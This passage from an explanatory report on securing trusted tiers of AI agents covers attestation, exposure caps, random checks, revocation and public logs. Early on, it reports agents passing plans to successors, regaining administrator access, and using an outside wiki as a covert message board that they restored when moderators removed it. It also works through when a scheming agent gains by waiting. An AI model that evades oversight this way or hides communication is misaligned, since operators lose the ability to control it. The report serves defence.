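An agent that keeps its memory between tasks could benefit later from trust it earns now. It could also keep a harmful instruction that someone else planted. In one experiment that Matsuoka describes, an instruction in an agent's startup settings survived five restarts in all 90 trials. Running the agent in an environment that the operator discards afterwards prevented this.

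The Hugging Face case shows that a plan can outlast an agent even if the agent remembers nothing. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with a larger budget, which then directed work by hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the internal service.

Agents may also leave notes outside the company that runs them. According to TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits on a German programming wiki that agents had used as a message board for about two months from May. When moderators began removing their content, the agents created backup pages. The researchers attributed the activity to OpenAI's agents partly because of account names and server logs, which are circumstantial evidence.

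Training can also preserve habits. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became much more common during one of the training runs behind its research model. Deleting the agents' messages would not remove a tendency the model had already learned.

This continuity could make waiting more worthwhile. If a company has a 5 percent chance of replacing an agent in any week, the agent has a 26 percent chance of lasting six months. If the agent can hand its plan to a successor, and the chance of losing the plan is 1 percent a week, the plan has a 77 percent chance of lasting that long.

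In the earlier invented example, an immediate attack gained 10, while waiting lost 5 but offered a 30 percent chance of gaining 100. If that 30 percent does not include the risk of replacement, waiting is worth about 3 when the plan ends with the agent's replacement, so attacking at once is better. If a successor can continue the plan, waiting is worth about 18, so waiting is better. Frequent replacement therefore offers much less protection if the agents' notes, shared files and training carry over.

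### What would count as evidence of patience

To show that an agent was patient, investigators would need to find an earlier opportunity that it recognised and deliberately passed up. The best evidence would be reasoning the agent wrote at the time, explaining that it was holding back for a larger gain later. The Hugging Face agents often stated their plans explicitly, but future models may reveal less. TNW cites a report that OpenAI's newer Astra model obscures more of its internal processes.

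Researchers could also test for patience without relying on what an agent writes. They could give many copies of an agent a harmless decoy that looks like a small opportunity to do damage. They would tell half the copies that good behaviour will bring wider access, and the other half that their access will never change. An agent that acts on impulse should take the decoy about equally often in both groups, while a patient one should take it less often in the group that expects wider access.

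Suppose 20 of 100 copies took the decoy when their access was fixed, but only 5 of 100 did when they expected more access. Chance alone probably wouldn't explain the difference. But an honest agent might also be more careful if it wanted wider access for its work. The researchers would therefore have to grant the promised access and offer a larger decoy. If the copies that had held back then took it, that would be much stronger evidence that they had been waiting. Finding no difference would be less informative, because an agent that recognised the test could behave well throughout.

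## How a trusted tier for AI agents can be designed

An operator can decide how to run a vetted tier without knowing whether AI agents are patient, because many of the same measures limit the damage from a patient infiltrator, an honest agent that someone has hijacked, and an agent that breaks rules to finish its task. Some of these measures apply when an agent joins the tier, some while it works there, and some when it leaves.

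### Admission: one exact version

An operator should approve one exact version of an agent. It can record the version as a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and refuse to run anything with a different hash. An agent consists of more than its model, so Matsuoka recommends also recording the versions of its prompt templates, skills, tool descriptions and approved memory, and treating a change to any of them as a new release.

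This would have stopped the ShadyPanda backdoor from reaching browsers automatically, although a reviewer might still have approved the update. It would not have stopped AIR's test skill, whose files never changed after approval. To stop that skill, the operator would also have had to block it from loading new instructions from the web.

The main burden is repeated approval. If a company runs 50 kinds of agent, each with ten components that each change once a month, it has 500 changes to approve every month. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 167 hours, or one full-time job. Automated tests could handle minor changes, leaving people to review new permissions. An agent's working memory changes too often for a fixed hash, so Matsuoka suggests recording where each entry came from and never letting untrusted material create a permission.

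Attestation shows that what is running matches the hash of what the operator approved. The strongest form uses a hardware enclave, a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory so the computer's owner and other programs cannot read it. When a program starts inside the enclave, the chip computes the program's hash and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. Other services can compare that hash with the approved one before giving the agent credentials.

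A sleeper model would pass attestation, because the backdoor is part of the approved model. Attestation also does not cover hostile instructions that an agent reads later. The enclave's secrecy, which protects an honest agent from outsiders, can also hide an infiltrator from the operator. The operator therefore still has to monitor what leaves the enclave. In 2025, researchers published attacks that weakened some commercial enclaves, which is another reason not to rely on attestation alone.

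### Membership: least privilege and exposure caps

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cybersecurity agencies, describes a calendar assistant with too much access, which can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Matsuoka adds that no single agent should have both unrestricted access to confidential data and a free choice of where to send it.

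Ordinary software outside the model should enforce these limits. In one experiment that Matsuoka cites, the most specific written warning to agents reduced an attack's success rate only from 65 to 37 percent, while running the agents in a closed environment stopped the full attack every time. None of the 82 public configurations in the same study had that protection switched on. Strict limits also hinder legitimate work. CaMeL, a system that controls which data an agent may pass to which tool, completed 67 percent of the tasks in a standard test with its security guarantee in place, though an unprotected agent would probably have failed some of the remaining tasks too.

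An exposure cap limits how much one agent can spend, delete or export in a given time. Its effect is easy to calculate if the damage is steady:

loss = number of compromised agents × daily loss per agent × days until discovery.

Suppose a tier contains two compromised agents, each able to cost the company $5,000 a day, and nobody notices for 90 days.

| Most each agent can cost | Found after 90 days | Found after 9 days |
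|---|---|---|
| $5,000 a day | $900,000 | $90,000 |
| $500 a day | $90,000 | $9,000 |

If the damage is steady, finding the agents ten times sooner reduces the loss as much as making the cap ten times lower, and doing both reduces it by 99 percent. If an infiltrator instead waits and then takes as much as it can in one day, discovery on the ninth day comes too late, but the cap still limits the loss from two agents to $1,000. An operator can also set the cap in advance, while the time to discovery depends partly on how the infiltrator behaves.

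Members must not be able to bypass a cap, since the Drift attackers gained the power to bypass withdrawal limits. A cap also works only for harm that the operator can count. For example, a cap on the amount of data exported may not stop someone from leaking a single password, which could cause a huge loss.

Honest agents will sometimes need to exceed the cap. If each of 200 agents does so once a day and a person takes five minutes to approve each request, approvals take about 17 hours a day. At $60 an hour, that costs $90,000 over 90 days. The cap saves $810,000 in the example, so it pays for itself if the chance of having two such infiltrators is above about 11 percent.

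### Random checks that never fall to zero

If reviewers inspect a share *f* of an agent's actions at random and recognise a harmful one with probability *s*, the agent will commit on average

1/(*f* × *s*)

harmful actions before they catch it, counting the one that exposes it. With 5 percent of actions inspected and a 60 percent chance of recognising harm, an agent that does harm once a day lasts about 33 days. Inspecting 20 percent shortens that to about eight days. If the share falls to zero, the reviewers never catch it, which is one reason to keep a floor on checks, as the RAND airport model does.

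Reviewers can rarely inspect a fifth of all actions. If 200 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, that would mean 40,000 daily inspections. But if only ten of each agent's daily actions could do serious damage, inspecting a fifth of those requires 400. Reviewers should still check a small random sample of the other actions in case the harm takes an unexpected form. They should choose at random in both groups because an infiltrator that can predict the inspections will behave well during them.

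Operators should not relax checks on an agent only because it has behaved well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend phased deployment, in which an agent gets more access and independence as the operator learns its limits. This is a good way to find incompetent agents, but it also rewards an infiltrator for waiting. Operators can reduce the problem by increasing scrutiny whenever they widen access, and by capping access however long an agent's record is, since the risk of losing a good reputation does not deter a saboteur.

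### Expiry, delayed updates and independent approval

**Expiring approval.** The six agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose permissions the company checked only once, at deployment. Other agents came to trust it, and an attacker who took over one of its minor tools could change contracts and approve payments. Credentials that expire when a job ends would have given the attacker less time to act. Approval of the agent itself could also lapse after three months, for example, unless someone renews it, which would remove forgotten agents.

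Renewing an agent's trusted status helps only if the reviewer looks for something new. The FBI re-investigated Hanssen once and did not follow up the leads. Reviewing 200 AI agents every three months, at an hour each, would take 800 hours a year, so an operator may prefer to review high-exposure agents often and the rest once a year.

**A delay before updates.** Operators can delay agent updates with the same cooldowns used for software packages. In July 2025 an official release of Amazon's coding assistant for the VS Code editor contained an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources. According to Matsuoka, the instruction failed only because of an error in the code, and Amazon then issued a clean version. Customers who delayed updating until then never received the harmful version.

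A delay also postpones security fixes. An operator can make an exception for urgent ones, but an infiltrator would describe its own update as urgent, so someone other than the publisher should confirm that the flaw exists and that the update fixes it.

**Independent approval.** For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies recommend approval by several agents. For high-stakes actions, they also recommend approval by a human. The approvers should not all be copies of one model, because copies could share a hidden flaw. They also need different information. One could read the agent's explanation for a payment, while another sees only the bank's record of the recipient and the supplier's original contract. A misleading explanation could then deceive the first approver without affecting the second.

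Adding approvers also leads to more mistaken refusals. If two approvers each independently block 2 percent of legitimate payments, the company will hold up about 4 percent of them.

### Exit: revocation and recovery

Revocation takes effect only when services check the registry. If they check once an hour, a revoked agent keeps its access for 30 minutes on average. An agent that does $5,000 of damage a day would do about $100 in that time, but a fast theft could be finished before access ends, as the Drift theft took only about 12 minutes. Checking the registry before every sensitive action removes the delay, but work then stops whenever the registry is unavailable. The agencies prefer agents to stop and ask a person in uncertain cases, which is sensible for payments but could be dangerous for an agent that keeps essential equipment running.

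An agent may also have passed some of its authority to other agents. The guidance calls for recording each grant and giving it an expiry time, so that an operator can find and cancel these grants without the delay that Binance faced.

Removing a member can also cause harm. Pautsch and colleagues recall the left-pad incident, in which the removal of a trivial package from npm disrupted thousands of software projects. An operator should know which services depend on each agent and have replacements ready for the important ones. Otherwise, it may hesitate to remove a dangerous agent.

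Replacing a compromised agent's model may not fix the agent. In May 2026, malware in about 323 npm packages added itself to the startup settings of coding agents, where it would have survived a change of model. Matsuoka recommends rebuilding an agent's memory, skills and settings from trustworthy records, and stopping other agents from copying the contaminated material back. Restored agents should regain access gradually.

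Recovery fails if an infiltrator can damage the backups and logs it depends on. Ordinary agents should therefore be unable to alter either, and at least one backup should be offline or under separate administration. These measures require more storage and slow restoration, and they cannot undo a leak.

### DigiNotar and public logs

Web browsers depend on a vetted tier of certificate authorities, organisations that confirm which cryptographic key belongs to which website. Browsers accept certificates from any authority in the tier, and most authorities can issue one for almost any site. Someone who takes over one authority can therefore impersonate websites that have never dealt with it.

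This happened to DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, in 2011. Intruders broke in that June and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one on 10 July for Google's sites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the public. In late August an Iranian user reported a warning from the Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the authorities that could vouch for Google. By then, someone had used the certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran.

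The intruders had tampered with logs on the servers they controlled, so investigators could not be sure they had found every false certificate. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it went bankrupt in September. Revoking trust was disruptive, even after everyone knew DigiNotar was unsafe, because so many legitimate sites relied on it. Many Dutch government sites used its certificates, and Microsoft delayed the update that revoked them in the Netherlands at the government's request.

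Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs to which anyone can add a certificate. Each log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole log. Changing or removing an old entry would change that final hash, so nobody can do it unnoticed. Proving that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries takes about 30 hashes, because each step halves the number of entries left to consider.

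Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates from public authorities to come with signed promises from log operators to add them to public logs. An attacker who wants a false certificate to work in Chrome therefore has to make it public, and the website's owner can find it by watching the logs. Log operators typically have up to a day to add an entry, so under this rule Google could have discovered the false certificate of 10 July within about a day instead of seven weeks later.

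The log does not prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate or revoke one already issued, and it helps only if someone checks it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public service. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until other people reported them in September 2025.

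An agent registry could log every admission, new version, change of owner and revocation in the same way. A company could then discover an impostor using its name, and outsiders could check whether the registry had secretly admitted someone. Zhang and colleagues include such logs in their design. A log would not expose an infiltrator that registered under its own name, just as publishing releases openly did not by itself expose Jia Tan.

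### One large tier or several small ones

Splitting a tier limits the damage one infiltrator can do. Suppose an infiltrator in one large tier could do $10 million of damage, and the chance of having one is 2 percent a year. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. If the operator divides the tier into ten, each with $1 million at stake and an independent 2 percent chance of infiltration, the expected loss stays the same, but losing $10 million would require infiltrators in all ten at once. However, the chance of at least one infiltration rises to about 18 percent a year.

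Small tiers are also less attractive to an infiltrator that has to spend months earning trust, because the reward is smaller. But ten tiers need ten admission checks. If the operator splits one budget among them and each check becomes twice as likely to admit an infiltrator, the expected loss doubles. It may be better to keep one strong admission check and divide only the access behind it.

The tiers have to be separate in practice, because tiers that share passwords, administrators or a model can still fail together, and agents can carry a problem from one tier to another in their messages. Matsuoka gives an example with invented figures for two groups of agents. Before someone removes it, each compromised agent in the first group compromises on average 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the second. Each one in the second group compromises 0.45 in its own and 0.55 in the first. Either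 group would recover if isolated, because each compromised agent compromises on average fewer than one other in its own group. When the groups are connected, they keep reinfecting each other, and the total number of compromised agents grows by about 9 percent a round.

In general, if *a* and *d* are the rates within the groups, both below 1, and *b* and *c* are the rates between them, the problem grows when

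*b* × *c* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*).

Here the left side is 0.22 and the right side is about 0.14. Matsuoka's figures imply that, with restricted messages, protected settings and faster removal, the number of compromised agents would fall by about 62 percent each round. An operator should therefore measure what passes between its tiers before treating them as separate.

### Checking identity or checking each action

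A vetted tier normally checks an agent once and then relies on the agent's status. The alternative is zero trust, which the US standards agency NIST set out in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). A policy decision point judges each request using the sender's identity, the state of the sender's device, the sensitivity of the resource and other current information, and another component enforces the decision. Being inside the network or having passed an earlier check is never enough to gain access.

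In the example of the imaginary procurement agent, an identity check would confirm that the agent's key was genuine and let the attacker's payments through. A check on each action could verify that the payee was an existing supplier, that the amount matched an order and that nobody had recently changed the bank details. The agencies recommend checking identity and authorisation again for each request, because an agent can otherwise keep using an old "allow" decision after circumstances have changed.

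A system that checks each action must still check the agent's identity to determine whose permissions to apply and whom to hold responsible. It can also keep the vetted tier, using membership to decide which agents are eligible for certain actions while still reviewing those actions.

The main weakness is that a harmful action may look the same as a permitted one. An agent allowed to pay invoices can pay a convincing false invoice, and a series of individually harmless requests can together cause a leak. People also have to write the rules, and they tend to add exceptions when the rules block too much honest work. The policy decision point is also a target because whoever controls it can approve anything, a threat NIST lists in its guidance on zero trust. Changes to the rules therefore need the same independent approval and tamper-proof logs as a large payment.

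### Matsuoka's defensive cut sets

With so many possible measures, an operator needs to know which combination is enough. To answer this, Matsuoka looks for cut sets, groups of conditions that an operator could block to make a disaster impossible, provided that every condition in the group is blocked. In the disaster he looked for in his review, many agents carry a hidden harmful rule and later act on it together.

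An infiltration causes lasting damage only if six conditions all hold. The rule must exist, survive until someone needs it and become active. The agents must have the authority to act and an important target within reach, and the operator must fail to contain the damage and recover. Reliably blocking any one of these conditions is enough to prevent lasting damage.

If the operator cannot guarantee that, it can stop the rule from reaching many agents. The rule could arrive in a shared release, enter the agents' memory or settings later, or spread from agent to agent. The first two routes also need a signal that reaches many agents. This gives two more cut sets:

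| Block all of these | What remains possible if one is missing |
|---|---|
| Widespread signals and spread between agents | Without the first, a shared signal could activate rules already in place. Without the second, agents could still pass the rule on |
| Harmful releases, later changes to memory and settings, and spread between agents | The rule could still reach many agents by whichever route is open |

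Scanning new models is not enough on its own, because it covers only one route of infiltration. Limiting agents' authority and protecting recovery also makes sense, because an operator can verify that an agent has no permission to delete backups but probably cannot prove that a large model has no hidden rule.

These conditions are yes-or-no, but real controls sometimes fail. Matsuoka acknowledges that the conclusions assume every action passes through the control and no unknown route bypasses it. Protected recovery also helps only against damage that an operator can reverse. For theft of confidential data, the useful step is to remove the agents' authority to read the data or send it out.

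### Official guidance in 2026

On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from six agencies. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until standards mature. Many companies already use agents beyond those limits. The guidance lists more than 100 practices, including checking agents against a trusted registry and refusing any that are unlisted, but does not estimate how much each practice reduces risk. A small company could reasonably start with narrow permissions, caps and backups, which work even if it misjudges an agent.

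In October, after the Hugging Face break-in, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. They include strict allowlists for network access, single-use computing environments, and ways to stop agents quickly. Under these practices, operators should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security mistakes.

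Another of the ten practices is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents, which might have kept OpenAI's agents from setting up a new message board in July. The practices address planted infiltrators less directly. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the actions of a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so those actions do not count as the primary cause of what the agencies call a control incident. Many of the same controls would still limit the damage from an infiltrator.

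NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST followed this in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). On 9 November, it released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to limit them (NIST, 2026), which is open for comment until 18 December. Operators choosing a registry now may therefore have to change it when the standards are final.

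### Cost, exclusion and the power of the registry

The cost and delay of these measures come mostly from people. The prototype by Zhang and colleagues registered an agent in 58 milliseconds on average and found one in 25 milliseconds, but a human approval can take hours if the approver is asleep. Operators can reserve human approval for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, and use automatic caps for the rest. If the agent is still slower than an employee, the task may not be a good one to automate yet.

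An admission check will also reject some honest applicants. If it wrongly rejects 2 percent of 10,000 applicants, it excludes 200 honest ones. In the airport model, a rejected traveller joins the ordinary line, but a small company whose agent cannot enter a major registry may lose most of its customers. A registry can reduce this harm by giving reasons for rejections, having appeals heard by someone who wasn't involved in the decision, and keeping a route open for unvetted agents with low caps. That route also lets rejected applicants earn money while they correct a mistake.

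Several of the measures conflict with privacy. The six agencies recommend monitoring prompts, tool use and internal reasoning, all of which may contain customers' secrets, and a complete log would be another concentrated target. A registry can keep its records private, with separate staff controlling access, and publish hashes that prove the records are unchanged. Deleting old records also protects privacy, but an operator that deletes them after 30 days cannot investigate an infiltrator who waited six months. Keeping a limited record of permissions and high-impact actions for longer is a reasonable compromise.

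Whoever runs the registry can shut out a competitor, favour its own agents or give in to government pressure. Pautsch and colleagues warn about unexplained removals and closed systems controlled by a few companies, and suggest public records of decisions and community boards to settle disputes. Fair procedures take time, but a dangerous agent has to lose its access at once. The registry could suspend an agent for a few days on its own authority and need an outside panel's agreement to exclude it for longer.

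Zhang and colleagues propose a central authority above the registries. It could remove a corrupt registry but would have even more power than the registries. Customers have better protection if they can move an agent's records to another registry and choose which registries to trust. They would then have to judge the registries themselves, and a careless customer might choose the one with the weakest checks.
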